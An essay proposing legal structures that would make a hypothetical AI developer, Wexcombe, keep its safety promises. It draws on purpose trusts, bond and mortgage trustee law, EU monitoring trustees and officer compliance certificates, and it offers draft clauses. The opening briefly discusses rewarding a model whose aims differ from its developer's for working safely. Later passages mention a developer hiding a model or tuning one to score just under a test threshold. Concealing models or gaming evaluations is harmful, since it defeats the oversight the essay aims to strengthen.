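Some people want developers to make promises to AI systems, which can't own property, sign contracts or sue. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025), Cleo Nardo considers a developer that wants to offer a model a later reward for working safely, even if the model's aims differ from the developer's. The model has little reason to accept if it can't hold the developer to the deal. Nardo proposes that the developer make a legally binding promise to human intermediaries, who could sue if it didn't deliver.

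The intermediaries would act much like a bond trustee, with the AI in the bondholders' position. A bondholder can sue a trustee that neglects its duties, but an AI would have no remedy against an intermediary that sided with the developer or lost interest. A private trust wouldn't solve this, because the law doesn't recognise an AI system as a beneficiary. A purpose trust might, since it needs no beneficiary and could name an enforcer to supervise the intermediaries.

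That extension is an inference, not part of Nardo's proposal, and it requires the model to trust the enforcer. The public is slightly better off because it can read the Trustee's reports and complain. Neither the model nor the public can choose or dismiss the person who holds the promise on its behalf, so the terms for selecting that person matter a great deal.

### A trust for Wexcombe

Wexcombe should use a Delaware purpose trust to hold its promises. This trust would hold the same kind of property as an indenture trust but wouldn't need bondholders. No developer appears to have set one up, so the terms below are an untested proposal, and the amounts are invented.

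> The Trustee holds Wexcombe's promises, and a fund of $20 million that Wexcombe pays on signing, for the purpose of making Wexcombe keep those promises. The Enforcers are the hospital group and the university security institute named in the schedule. Either may ask a court to order the Trustee to do its duty, and the fund will pay its reasonable costs. Wexcombe, its staff, its investors and its competitors may not serve as Trustee or Enforcer. The Enforcers together may replace the Trustee. If an Enforcer resigns, the other will choose a successor. If neither remains, a court will choose both. Any change to these terms needs the consent of the Trustee and both Enforcers. Wexcombe and its stockholders may propose changes but not make them. Wexcombe may not withdraw money from the fund. If the trust ends, the remaining money will go to research on preventing cyberattacks.

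The agreement with Wexcombe still allows only the Trustee to sue the company. If the quarterly list is missing in January, the Trustee should demand it. If the Trustee does nothing, the hospital group or the institute can ask a court to make it act, so Wexcombe can no longer escape enforcement just because the Trustee is timid. At the $2 million per lawsuit assumed earlier, the fund would pay for ten cases, or fewer once the Trustee had paid for its ordinary work.

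Clause 3 differs from Anthropic's arrangement, in which the company can enforce the Trust. Anthropic had reason to choose this because its trustees choose most of the board and could do great damage if they acted badly. Wexcombe's Trustee can only make the company do what it has already promised. If the Trustee brings a bad case, Wexcombe can defend itself in court, so it doesn't need the power to supervise the Trustee.

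The same difference justifies clause 5. A failsafe for stockholders makes some sense if a few unelected trustees could otherwise control a company indefinitely, but much less for Wexcombe's contract, which already requires the Trustee to accept harmless changes.

A charitable trust is the closest alternative to a purpose trust. It would add the attorney general, at no cost to the fund, as an enforcer who can't be bought off with a discount on Wexcombe's services. But a court or tax authority would first have to accept the purpose as charitable, which could be difficult if the agreement came out of a commercial deal and gave special protection to a large customer. Wexcombe might also hesitate to let a politician oversee its trustee. With a purpose trust, the parties know in advance that the form is valid and who can enforce it.

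A charitable trust would be the better choice if no suitable enforcers could be found for a purpose trust. A purpose trust whose enforcers are the company's friends is worse than a charitable trust under an attorney general who pays it little attention, because the attorney general might still take an interest after a scandal.

The hospital group uses Wexcombe's model, so Wexcombe could offer it a lower price at renewal, which might make the group less eager to complain. The university institute is there partly for that reason, and it should take no money from Wexcombe. Both enforcers also need to receive the same reports as the Trustee. Otherwise they would have to ask the Trustee whether it had overlooked anything.

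## What a trustee must do before and after a breach

The hospital group and the university institute can ask a court to make Wexcombe's Trustee perform its duties, but so far the Trustee has only promised to monitor the commitment. If it opens each quarterly list, checks the date and files the list, it can argue that it has monitored the commitment. American bond law would mostly support a trustee that behaved this way, at least until something had visibly gone wrong.

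### Section 315, step by step

Section 315 of the Trust Indenture Act of 1939 (*Duties and responsibility of the trustee* in the U.S. Code) holds trustees to a light standard before a default and a much stricter one after it. The indenture defines "default", so the company and its lawyers largely decide when the stricter standard begins.

Before a default, the trustee is liable only if it fails to do something that the indenture specifically requires. Unless it acts in bad faith, it can treat the certificates it receives as conclusively true. It must check that they have the form and content the indenture demands, but not that they are accurate. Suppose the shipping company secretly pledges its fleet to another lender in March, which breaks a covenant, and its finance director certifies in April that it has kept every covenant. A trustee that reads the certificate, finds it in order and files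 it has done its job. (New York courts, which hear many of these cases, add two duties of their own. The trustee must avoid conflicts of interest and take due care over basic clerical tasks.)

The trustee must tell the bondholders about any default it knows of within 90 days of the default. Unless the default is a missed payment, the trustee can withhold the notice if its directors or responsible officers decide in good faith that this is better for the bondholders, perhaps because publicity could turn a curable breach into a bankruptcy.

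After a default, the trustee must use its powers as a prudent person would in their own affairs. This duty gives it no new powers. A trustee that was always allowed to sue the shipping company but had no duty to may now have to sue if a prudent lender would.

An indenture can't excuse a trustee from its own negligence. But it protects the trustee from liability for following the bondholders' majority in good faith, and for an honest error of judgment if the trustee took care to find out the facts. Suing the trustee is also risky for a bondholder, because the court can make the losing side pay the other side's lawyers. This rule doesn't apply to holders of more than 10 percent of the bonds or to anyone suing for an overdue payment. The retired teacher, with $10,000 of a $500 million issue, holds only 0.002 percent, and so would be exempt only when suing for an overdue payment.

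Sometimes a trustee can't act before a default. A trustee for bondholders of the retailer Neiman Marcus sued over an alleged attempt to move assets out of creditors' reach. No New York court had decided whether a trustee could bring such a claim before an event of default. In 2020, a New York judge held that this indenture didn't allow it, according to Commercial Division Blog's *Indenture Did Not Permit Trustee to Sue to Protect Investor's Rights* (2020).

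### The mortgage trustees after 2008

Investors tested these rules after the American housing market collapsed. Before the crash, banks bought home loans, pooled thousands of them in trusts, and sold investors the right to the borrowers' payments. The sellers promised that the loans met certain standards and that they would fix or buy back any that didn't. Other companies, called servicers, collected the payments and dealt with borrowers who fell behind. A bank served as trustee, and it was often the only party that could readily enforce the sellers' promise to buy back bad loans.

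When the loans failed, investors sued the trustees. In three related cases against HSBC, they claimed $34 billion over 283 trusts, according to the law firm Orrick's *HSBC Motion to Dismiss Denied in Part in Trustee RMBS Suits*. They alleged that sellers had routinely ignored their own lending standards and invented information about borrowers, and that HSBC knew this but neither warned investors nor made the sellers buy the loans back.

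Most of these trusts fell outside the Trust Indenture Act, so investors had to rely on the contracts, which contained similar rules. Under the agreements in *NCUA v. U.S. Bank*, for example, the trustee had to act as a prudent person only if an event of default had occurred and the trustee had actual knowledge or written notice of it. The cases therefore often depended on what the trustee knew.

A trustee can be warned of problems without legally knowing of a default, as *Commerce Bank v Bank of N.Y. Mellon* (2016), a decision of New York's Appellate Division, shows. The contracts required Bank of New York Mellon, the trustee, to tell investors about events of default it knew of, but treated it as knowing of one only when a responsible officer had received written notice. The investors relied on an October 2010 letter from the law firm Gibbs & Bruns. The court held that the letter was not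 notice of an event of default, because it described problems that might become one with time. The investors also argued that government actions over bad servicing should have prompted the bank to investigate, but the court said that a trustee of mortgage securities has no duty to "nose to the source" of such problems. The investors kept some claims about the bank's own paperwork, such as whether it had put loan transfers in proper form.

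Investors did better at an early stage of the HSBC cases. In *Royal Park Investments SA/NA v. HSBC Bank USA National Association*, in June 2015, Judge Scheindlin allowed most of the contract claims she considered to proceed. HSBC argued that the investors had shown only that it should have known about the breaches, not that it did. She found it plausible to infer actual knowledge from the number of borrowers in default, the size of the losses, lawsuits over specific loans, and HSBC's own efforts to make the same sellers buy loans back. The investors would still have to prove that knowledge.

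HSBC also argued that its stricter duties had never begun because nobody had given the notice needed for an event of default. A servicer's breach became an event of default only if HSBC or another listed party gave the servicer written notice and the servicer then failed to cure the breach. Scheindlin rejected this circular argument because HSBC could have sent the notice itself. But in *Fixed Income Shares v. Citibank* (2018), the Appellate Division declined to excuse the lack of notice when the trustee had merely failed to send it and had not actively prevented an event of default.

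The investors also had difficulty proving their claims. A federal appeals court decided in 2014 that investors must prove a trustee's misconduct "loan-by-loan and trust-by-trust", which is expensive when each trust holds thousands of loans. Royal Park, a Belgian investment company, settled one of its cases against trustees in 2020. The law firm Nixon Peabody, in *Settlement favorable to RMBS trustee* (2020), attributes the settlement to Royal Park's unwillingness to prove misconduct in this way. It also reports that an Ohio appeals court ruled for Bank of New York Mellon in 2019. Nixon Peabody clearly sympathises with trustees, and settlements usually don't establish who was right, but the investors don't seem to have recovered anything close to what they claimed.

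Courts never fully settled what a trustee had to know before it had "discovered" a bad loan. According to Kramer Levin's *Some Pointers for Trustees From a Recent RMBS Case*, some required actual knowledge, while others thought that enough warning signs could create a duty to investigate.

### Why a trustee may prefer not to look

Fees and indemnities largely explain the trustees' behaviour. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trustee earns $10,000 a year from a bond that has a 5 percent chance of a hidden default. Investigating would cost $50,000. If the trustee found a default, it would have to act, which might cost it another $2 million that nobody had agreed to repay. The expected cost of investigating is therefore $50,000 plus 5 percent of $2 million, or $150,000, which is 15 years of fees.

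In general, let *q* be the chance of a hidden default, *c* the cost of looking for it, *d* the unpaid cost of acting on it, and *L* what the trustee would owe for having missed it. The trustee has a financial reason to look only if

*qL* > *c* + *qd*.

If the contract requires the trustee to act only on written notice, *L* is close to zero. The trustee's best choice is then not to look for a default, however likely one is.

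An indemnity, which is a promise to cover the trustee's costs and liabilities, reduces *d*. The contracts in the HSBC cases let investors demand a lawsuit against a seller or servicer if enough of them, usually holders of 25 percent, asked the trustee in writing and offered it a reasonable indemnity. Investors didn't need to do this before suing HSBC, the trustee, because asking a trustee to sue itself would be absurd. Bondholders face a similar requirement, which is hard to meet when they are scattered.

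When large investors did organise, a trustee could achieve a lot. Gibbs & Bruns wrote its letter to the trustee, Bank of New York Mellon, for a group of big institutions that held bonds backed by loans from Countrywide, a mortgage lender that Bank of America had bought. The talks that followed led in 2011 to an $8.5 billion settlement for 530 trusts. The trustee had no duty to look for defaults, and others had done so before it settled. Others also carried the risk, because the trustee had an indemnity for its part in the deal, which Bank of America guaranteed.

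### Did the trustees fail?

Critics can argue that these cases discredit trustees altogether. Investors relied on the trustee, the only party that could act for all of them, but it waited for a letter instead of acting. Congress had passed the 1939 Act because earlier trustees had failed investors, and the problem returned seventy years later with mortgage securities. A safety trustee appointed on similar terms would have read Wexcombe's lists without finding out what Wexcombe had omitted.

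The trustees reply that they did what investors paid for. They charged small fees for keeping records and passing on payments, and their contracts stated that they wouldn't investigate. Many investors were large institutions with lawyers and could have refused to buy. Matthew Ingber, who represented the trustees, warned in the New York Court of Appeals' *Oral Argument Transcript* (2023) against a ruling that would "transform every one of the trustee's rights into duties" without guidance on when to use them. A month later, the court agreed that under the agreements before it, trustees had no general duty to enforce the sellers' buy-back promises before an event of default.

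This is a good defence of the trustee banks, but it doesn't justify the contracts. Investors may have had the chance to refuse them, but the banks that created the securities chose the trustee and had no reason to pay for a vigilant one. It is also uncertain how much active trustees would have saved, because falling house prices caused much of the damage and some sellers went bankrupt. The cases are better evidence about trustees' incentives than about the losses they could have prevented. A trustee with a duty to investigate and the money to do so might have behaved differently, and Europe has had such trustees for decades.

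### Monitoring trustees in EU merger control

The European Commission can approve a merger on the condition that the companies keep their promises to change the deal, for example by selling a factory to preserve competition (*Commission notice on remedies acceptable under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004*, 2008). The Commission can't visit the factory every week to check that the companies aren't letting it deteriorate before the sale, so an independent person called a monitoring trustee watches whether they keep their promises.

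The companies propose one or more candidates for trustee, and the Commission approves one. The Commission has published model documents for the purpose since 2003 and last updated its model commitments in February 2025, according to the trustee firm Forvis Mazars. Under the usual terms, the trustee first sends the Commission a work plan for checking each promise. It has access to the companies' books, staff, sites and technical information. It reports to the Commission regularly, often monthly, and gives the companies a non-confidential version. The Commission can give the trustee instructions, but the companies can't, and they can dismiss the trustee only with the Commission's approval.

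*Commission Regulation (EC) No 1033/2008* allows companies to offer a trustee at their own expense as part of their promises. The trustee might go easy on the companies because they pay it, but the Commission reduces this risk by approving the appointment and refusing to accept limits on fees. *New EC Guidance on Merger Remedies*, an article published by Mondaq, advises companies to choose a trustee who doesn't treat the job as "a license to print money", so companies evidently worry that trustees will overcharge them.

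Another weakness is the small number of trustees. According to *Remedies in EU Merger Control*, only a handful of people and firms do this work, and a single case can occupy them for years. They depend on repeat business, but the companies choose them and the Commission must approve them, so they have a reason to satisfy both.

A monitoring trustee doesn't hold the companies' promises and can't sue over them. It only needs to observe because a powerful authority reads its reports. If the companies miss the deadline for selling the factory, the European Commission's model terms give a divestiture trustee an exclusive mandate to sell it for them. Wexcombe's Trustee would have to find the breach and then enforce the promise itself.

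### Why the court annulled Microsoft's trustee

The Commission tried to use a monitoring trustee outside merger control in March 2004, when it fined Microsoft €497 million, partly for withholding technical information that rivals needed to make their servers work with Windows. It also ordered Microsoft to disclose the information. Judging whether the disclosure was complete was technically hard, as is judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

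The judgment of the EU Court of First Instance (2007) describes the trustee the Commission wanted. He would give opinions on whether Microsoft was complying, on request or on his own initiative. He could hire experts, question staff, visit premises and read the source code, because only the code could settle a dispute about whether the published specifications were accurate. Microsoft would pay him. In October 2005, the Commission appointed Neil Barrett, a computer scientist Microsoft had proposed, and he brought in two professors as technical advisers, EUbusiness reported.

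In September 2007, the court upheld the fine but annulled most of the provision for the trustee. It accepted that the Commission could itself investigate Microsoft and could hire an outside expert to help. But this trustee would act independently of both the Commission and Microsoft, take requests from third parties, and have access to the company for an unlimited time. In effect, the Commission had handed its investigative powers to a private person, which no law allowed it to do.

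The Commission argued that the arrangement depended on Microsoft's consent. The court replied that, if so, there had been no need to order it. It also held that the Commission couldn't charge Microsoft for the cost of monitoring, because enforcement shouldn't depend on whether the company under investigation was willing and able to pay for it.

The court did not find fault with Barrett's work, and he kept working. The Commission refunded what Microsoft had spent on him and paid for his later work from the EU budget, according to *Commission Decision on the deletion of Article 7 of Decision 2007/53/EC* (2009). In March 2009, it replaced him with experts hired as needed, because they could give advice of similar quality and its procurement rules no longer suited a standing trustee. It also cited changes in Microsoft's behaviour, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *EC Eases Scrutiny in 2004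 Microsoft Antitrust Case* (2009).

Merging companies offer a trustee because they want permission to merge, whereas the European Commission ordered Microsoft to accept one. The court's objection to delegated powers therefore shouldn't affect a private contract like Wexcombe's. A regulator that wanted to impose a trustee on an AI developer would need a statute that clearly allowed it. The EU's AI Act goes some way towards this by letting the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models on its behalf.

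### What an AI trustee would need

What follows is an inference from the bond, mortgage and competition cases.

An AI trustee would need enough technical skill to run tests itself and notice if Wexcombe had made a model look weaker than it is, which a bank's trust department couldn't do. Barrett's arrangement, with a qualified person in charge and specialists for particular questions, is a better guide. The person in charge needs access to the model and the original test results, for the same reason Barrett needed the source code. Developers will object that this could expose trade secrets or details useful to attackers. The Trustee should therefore be able to request only what it needs to check the promises, and it should keep what it sees confidential.

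The $20 million fund keeps Wexcombe from withholding payment, but it will run down. If the Trustee spent $1.5 million a year on staff, computing and advice, and brought one $2 million lawsuit every four years, the fund would last ten years. A Trustee that expected the money to run out would be tempted to save it by not investigating, so Wexcombe should have to refill the fund.

Bond law's rules on conflicts of interest are too weak for a trustee that enforces safety commitments. In *Commerce Bank*, the Appellate Division held that a trustee doesn't have a conflict just because its relationship with the company is increasingly profitable. Investors must show something closer to an exchange of favours. Under that rule, a firm could earn $300,000 a year as Wexcombe's Trustee and $5 million from testing Wexcombe's models without having a conflict. A ban on other income from Wexcombe is easier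 to apply, though it will exclude some of the most capable testers. Extending the ban to every AI developer might leave nobody qualified, so a duty to disclose work for other developers is probably enough.

The Trustee also needs protection from lawsuits, or it will be afraid to accuse a company worth billions. But a Trustee protected from all lawsuits could ignore a breach without consequences. Bond law's protection for honest mistakes is a reasonable compromise because it doesn't cover carelessness about the facts. The Trustee should be liable if it had good reason to investigate and didn't, but not if it investigated and reached the wrong answer.

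That requires a duty to inquire before anyone has proved a breach, which is the largest departure from section 315. There is no missed payment to reveal a breach, so a model that Wexcombe has left off its list may never come to light. The duty should therefore start when the Trustee has reason to suspect a breach, whatever the source. Many suspicions will be wrong, as the earlier calculation about false alarms showed, but a private inquiry does much less damage than a public accusation.

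The table compares this design with the existing kinds of trustee. The last column is a proposal.

| | Bond trustee | EU merger trustee | Microsoft's trustee, as planned | Wexcombe's Trustee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The company | The companies propose, the Commission approves | Microsoft proposes, the Commission appoints | Wexcombe and its customer; the Enforcers can replace it |
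| Who pays | The company, or the bondholders out of recoveries | The companies | Microsoft | A fund that Wexcombe must refill |
| What it can see | Certificates and reports | Books, staff, sites, technical information | The same, plus source code | Models, test results, computing records, staff |
| Must it look for breaches? | Not before a default | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who acts on a breach | The trustee | The Commission | The Commission | The Trustee |

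### The duties clause

Wexcombe and the Trustee could add these terms to their agreement. The figures are again invented.

> 1. The Trustee will employ or hire experts who can run the tests in the schedule. Neither the Trustee nor its experts may take other money from Wexcombe while they serve or for two years afterwards, and they must tell the Enforcers about any work for other AI developers.
> 2. Within five working days of a request, Wexcombe will give the Trustee any model, test result, record of computing use or interview with staff that it reasonably needs to check the promises. The Trustee and the Enforcers will keep this material confidential, except where a court needs it.
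> 3. The Trustee will send the Enforcers a work plan each January. After each quarter, it will send them everything it received from Wexcombe under the promises, and a report on what it checked, what it found and what Wexcombe declined to show it.
> 4. The Trustee may rely on a statement by Wexcombe until it has reason to doubt it. If anything gives the Trustee reason to suspect a breach, it must start an inquiry within five working days, even if nobody has sent it formal notice.
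> 5. For the purposes of this agreement, the Trustee knows whatever a reasonable inquiry under clause 4 would have revealed.
> 6. If the Trustee concludes that a breach is more likely than not, it must tell Wexcombe and the Enforcers in writing within five working days. It must then use its powers as a prudent person with its technical knowledge would.
> 7. If the fund falls below $15 million, Wexcombe will restore it to $20 million within 30 days, but it need not pay more than $10 million in any year.
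> 8. The fund will cover the Trustee and its experts against claims over work they did in good faith. It will not cover a failure to make an inquiry that clause 4 required.

Clause 5 prevents the Trustee from protecting itself by staying ignorant, as the mortgage trustees could. This raises *L* in the earlier formula, while the fund pays for *c* and *d*. The letter under clause 6 counts as the Trustee's written allegation, so it also starts the 90-day freeze on weakening the promises and, where Wexcombe has a right to cure, the 10-day cure period. Clause 7 also gives the agreement a small payment stream, so if Wexcombe doesn't refill the fund, the Trustee can prove the breach with a bank statement and sue for a definite sum.

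Suppose that in February an engineer at Wexcombe anonymously tells the Trustee that her team has spent months using a powerful model that was missing from January's list. Under the contracts in *Commerce Bank*, a trustee could probably have ignored her, because an anonymous tip about a possible problem isn't written notice of an event of default. Clause 4 instead gives the Trustee five working days to start an inquiry. It asks for the team's computing records and finds a large training run that doesn't match any model on the list. Wexcombe says the run failed and it deleted the result. The Trustee can interview the team and look for traces of the model in the records, but if it finds none, it will have to decide how much weight to give Wexcombe's account.

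## Compliance certificates signed by officers

The Trustee could more easily weigh Wexcombe's story about the deleted run if someone at the company had signed a statement about January's list. Wexcombe publishes the list in the company's name, so if it is false, the Trustee can't tell whether an executive lied, a manager forgot, or nobody asked the engineers. Bond issuers give their trustees a signed, dated certificate each year, and a similar document from Wexcombe would show who vouched for the list.

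### What a signature adds

If Wexcombe's chief executive and head of safety had been required to certify in January that the list was complete, they would have had good reason to ask every team first, since they would have had to answer for any omission. They would probably have wanted each team head's reply in writing. The engineer's manager would then have had to disclose the model or lie to his superiors in a signed reply.

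The date on the certificate also helps, because if an email shows that the head of safety knew about the model in December, she can't claim in March that she has only just heard of it. An officer can keep quiet about a breach without necessarily lying, but she does lie if she signs a certificate saying there were no breaches when she knows otherwise. Courts usually find a knowing lie easier to punish than a broken promise.

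The value of the signature depends on what the officer certifies. She might certify a fact, such as "Wexcombe released no model above the threshold without the testers' approval." If that is untrue, the certificate is false, however careful she was. She might certify her knowledge after an inquiry, such as "I questioned the head of every team, read the testers' reports, and know of no such release." That remains true even if a team head deceived her. Or she might certify that the company's controls are adequate, such as "Our systems would block the release of an untested model, and we checked them in November." This doesn't establish whether an untested model was released that quarter, since someone may get round sound controls and nobody may exploit broken ones.

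Officers prefer to certify only what they already know, without promising to investigate. An officer can most comfortably sign the statement "To my knowledge, there has been no breach" if she has asked nobody. This wording rewards ignorance, as did the mortgage trustees' contracts, which required trustees to act only when they received written notice.

### Four certificates in use

American bond law requires little more than that sentence. Under section 314(a)(4) of the Trust Indenture Act, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, a company's chief executive, chief financial officer or chief accounting officer must give the trustee a "brief certificate" at least once a year "as to his or her knowledge" of the company's compliance. Other certificates under section 314, such as the one a company needs before it can take back pledged property, must describe the investigation behind them, but Congress exempted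 the annual certificate from this requirement. The annual certificate is usefully strict about cure periods, which the officer must ignore. If the shipping company has broken a covenant and still has 40 days to fix it, its officer must report the breach anyway.

Congress demanded much more of companies' financial reports in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. They certify that, based on their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood and the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls and state that they have recently evaluated them. Finally, they confirm that they have told the auditors about any significant weaknesses in those controls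 and any fraud, "whether or not material", by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

Section 906, which is part of the federal criminal code (Title 18), adds a shorter statement that the report "fully complies" with securities law. Officers certify this as a fact, without reference to their knowledge. But an officer commits a crime only by signing the statement while knowing that the report doesn't comply. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the officer signs wilfully.

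The Federal Trade Commission applied the same idea to privacy when it settled with Facebook in July 2019. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which took effect that April, names Mark Zuckerberg as a signatory for as long as he runs the company. Each quarter, he and the compliance officers must certify that Facebook's privacy programme meets the order's requirements "in all material respects" and that the company isn't aware of any material lapse that it has neither corrected nor disclosed to the FTC. Once a year, they must certify compliance with the whole order. In a statement defending the settlement, the FTC majority (2019) said that false certificates would expose the signatories to personal liability, including criminal penalties.

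The order is less strict with Zuckerberg than that suggests. He "shall rely" solely on his own knowledge, certificates from the staff who run the programme, and certain reports, which makes it hard to argue that he should have investigated further. Facebook can also omit a lapse it has already corrected, so the FTC may never learn of it from the certificate. The rule on records is better because Facebook must keep for five years any document that calls its compliance into question, which preserves evidence of what the signatories could have known.

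New York's cybersecurity rule for banks, insurers and other financial companies (23 NYCRR 500.17) requires each company, by 15 April each year, to certify that it materially complied during the previous year or acknowledge that it did not, according to Big I New York, an association of insurance agents. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer sign either document. A certificate must be based on enough data and documents to demonstrate compliance. An acknowledgment must identify every section of the rule the company materially failed to meet, describe the extent of the failure, and give a timetable for fixing it or confirm that it has been fixed, according to an article on JD Supra.

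The state added the acknowledgment in November 2023. Before that, a company with a known gap could certify compliance falsely or file nothing. Under the new rule, a company can still certify compliance after a violation that wasn't material. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS finalizes cybersecurity rule amendments* (2023) quotes the regulator confirming that it intended this.

| | Trust Indenture Act, section 314(a)(4) | Sarbanes-Oxley, sections 302 and 906 | Facebook order | New York cybersecurity rule |
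|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Chief executive, finance chief or chief accounting officer | Chief executive and finance chief | Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers | Highest-ranking executive and security chief |
| How often | At least yearly | With every quarterly and annual report | Quarterly, plus a wider certificate yearly | Yearly |
| What they certify | What the officer knows about compliance | Knowledge and controls (302), fact (906) | Material compliance, and no known lapse left uncorrected and undisclosed | Material compliance or material non-compliance |
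| Inquiry behind it | Need not describe any | Officers must evaluate controls | Only the sources the order lists | Data and documents that demonstrate compliance |
| Penalty for a false one | None in the section itself | Up to 20 years in prison and $5 million | Civil and criminal liability, according to the FTC's majority | Fines, so far mostly on companies |

New York's option changes what honesty costs. Let *A* be the cost to a company of admitting a breach, *F* the cost of getting caught with a false certificate, and *p* the chance of getting caught. The company has a financial reason to admit the breach only if

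*A* < *pF*.

In a hypothetical case where the penalty for a false certificate (*F*) is $10 million and the company has a 20 percent chance of getting caught, it will admit a breach only if the cost of doing so (*A*) is less than $2 million. Sarbanes-Oxley raises *F* with the threat of prison. New York lowers *A* by giving a company a routine way to admit a failure, although the company can still be fined for the failure.

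### Officers who signed false certificates

Section 906 carries prison terms, but to convict an officer, prosecutors have to prove what the officer knew. Their first case against a chief executive was against Richard Scrushy, who ran HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud and testified against him. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and in June 2005 a jury in Alabama acquitted him on every count. Weston Smith, one of the finance chiefs, went to prison after pleading guilty to charges that included certifying a false report.

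Civil cases are easier. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the SEC can sue officers who certify false reports, as well as those who don't certify at all. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires the chief executive and finance chief to return their bonuses and profits from selling company shares for the 12 months after the false accounts were issued. The court held that they owe this money even if the misconduct was someone else's. An officer can therefore lose a year's bonus without anyone proving that she lied, which gives her a strong reason to check the accounts before she signs.

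New York has fined companies for false cybersecurity certificates. In 2021, for example, the broker National Securities Corporation agreed to pay $3 million after the regulator found that it had certified compliance for 2019 without fully introducing a required login safeguard. The officer who had signed the certificate did not have to pay. In several of these cases, the regulator looked closely at the certificate only after hackers had broken in, so it could use the certificate to help punish the company but not to find the weakness in time.

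### Did certification improve company accounts?

The cleanest test of officers' certificates came just before Sarbanes-Oxley. In June 2002, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear that their recent reports were accurate, with most due to do so by 14 August. Since the reports were already public, researchers could look for the effect of the sworn statements alone. They compared each company's share price movement around the time it certified with the movement expected from the overall market.

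The results conflict. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that investors barely reacted. Chang, Chen and colleagues, in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006), found that certifying companies gained value and that the gap between buying and selling prices for their shares narrowed, a sign that traders worried less about hidden information. Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that shares in the 42 bank holding companies under the order rose unusually when the companies certified, and that the size of the rise was related to how opaque the bank was. Certification may therefore help most where outsiders can see least, which would be encouraging for AI, but 42 banks in one alarming summer are limited evidence.

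These studies measure what investors believed, not whether the accounts became more honest. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) examines the accounts of American companies from 1987 to 2005. Before the Act, companies increasingly used accounting estimates to raise their reported profits, for example by assuming that more customers would pay their bills. Afterwards, they did this less, but made more use of real business decisions to raise profits, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An officer can truthfully certify accounts that reflect such decisions.

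This shift can't be attributed to certification alone, because the same Act created a regulator for auditors and lengthened sentences for fraud, and executives had just watched Enron collapse. Still, a similar substitution seems likely in AI. If Wexcombe's officers had to certify test scores, falsifying a score would become riskier, and training a model to score just under the threshold would become more attractive by comparison.

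There is also little reason to think that signing by itself makes people honest. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people lied less on forms if they signed at the top instead of the bottom. Some of the same researchers later ran six more experiments and found no such effect, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers showed that the data from its field experiment were fabricated. If certificates work, it is probably because officers fear the consequences of signing a false one and ask questions before they sign.

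### Microsoft's missing browser screen

Microsoft's next dispute with the European Commission, after the one that led to Neil Barrett's appointment, involved no trustee. The Commission suspected that Microsoft was using Windows to favour its own browser, Internet Explorer. Microsoft settled the case in December 2009 by promising that for five years it would show European users a screen offering a choice of browsers. By November 2010, people had downloaded 84 million browsers through it, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013).

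Microsoft released the Windows 7 Service Pack 1 update in February 2011, and computers that came with the update didn't show the screen. That December, Microsoft sent the Commission its annual compliance report, which indicated that it was keeping its promise (Barker, 2012, writing in the *Financial Times*). The screen was still missing seven months later, when the Commission opened an investigation.

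Microsoft (2012) blamed a technical error and said it had believed the December report when filing it. There is no particular reason to doubt this. The engineers maintaining the software hadn't realised they needed to adapt it for the update. ITPro's *EU to revisit Microsoft browser case* quotes the company's estimate that it had missed roughly 28 million computers. The Commission's figure was lower, at 15 million users between May 2011 and July 2012, perhaps because the screen was meant only for people whose default browser was Internet Explorer.

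In March 2013, the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, the first time it had fined a company for breaking a promise of this kind. It reduced the amount because Microsoft had cooperated. The fine was about a tenth of the legal maximum but still came to €37 for each user who hadn't seen the screen.

An officer's signature on the December report might have changed nothing, because the engineers believed everything was working and would have told the officer so if asked. Finding the fault required starting up a new computer with Service Pack 1 and looking for the screen, which would have taken less than an hour. A certificate that had to describe such a check would probably have prevented the fine.

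Mackie (2013) recounts in *Microsoft Fined 561 Million Euros over Lack of Browser Choice* that the Commission had depended on Microsoft's own reports, and that rival browser makers reported the problem. They had noticed because they lost downloads when the choice screen was missing. No competitor would lose customers if Wexcombe left a model off its list, so a false certificate could go undetected for much longer.

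### Certificates in AI proposals and law

Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* outlines a law with some of these elements. The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework that names the corporate officer primarily responsible for it. Before deploying a model, a company would have to confirm separately that it had put the framework into practice. It would also have to certify its compliance on a public website. The law would ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance, and an attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations.

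The confirmation before deployment is the best part, because a yearly certificate may arrive months after a dangerous release. But the outline is only two pages long and leaves much unspecified. It names an officer and requires a certificate, but doesn't explicitly require the officer to sign it. It gives companies 30 days to cure violations, apparently even false statements, so a developer might escape a penalty by correcting its certificate after being caught. It covers only catastrophic risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and from models that act against their developers' and users' intentions. A criminal's use of Wexcombe's model to attack a hospital would fall outside that definition, and so would Wexcombe's main commitment.

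*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a February 2026 preprint, goes further by proposing personal liability. It argues that AI developers resemble the companies behind the accounting scandals because they know much more than outsiders, profit from favourable claims, and report on themselves without independent checks. It therefore proposes requiring personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. Much of the paper concerns chatbots that seem human enough to mislead vulnerable users, so it also proposes making developers disclose humanlike features and barring them from shifting blame to an AI system by treating it as a legal person.

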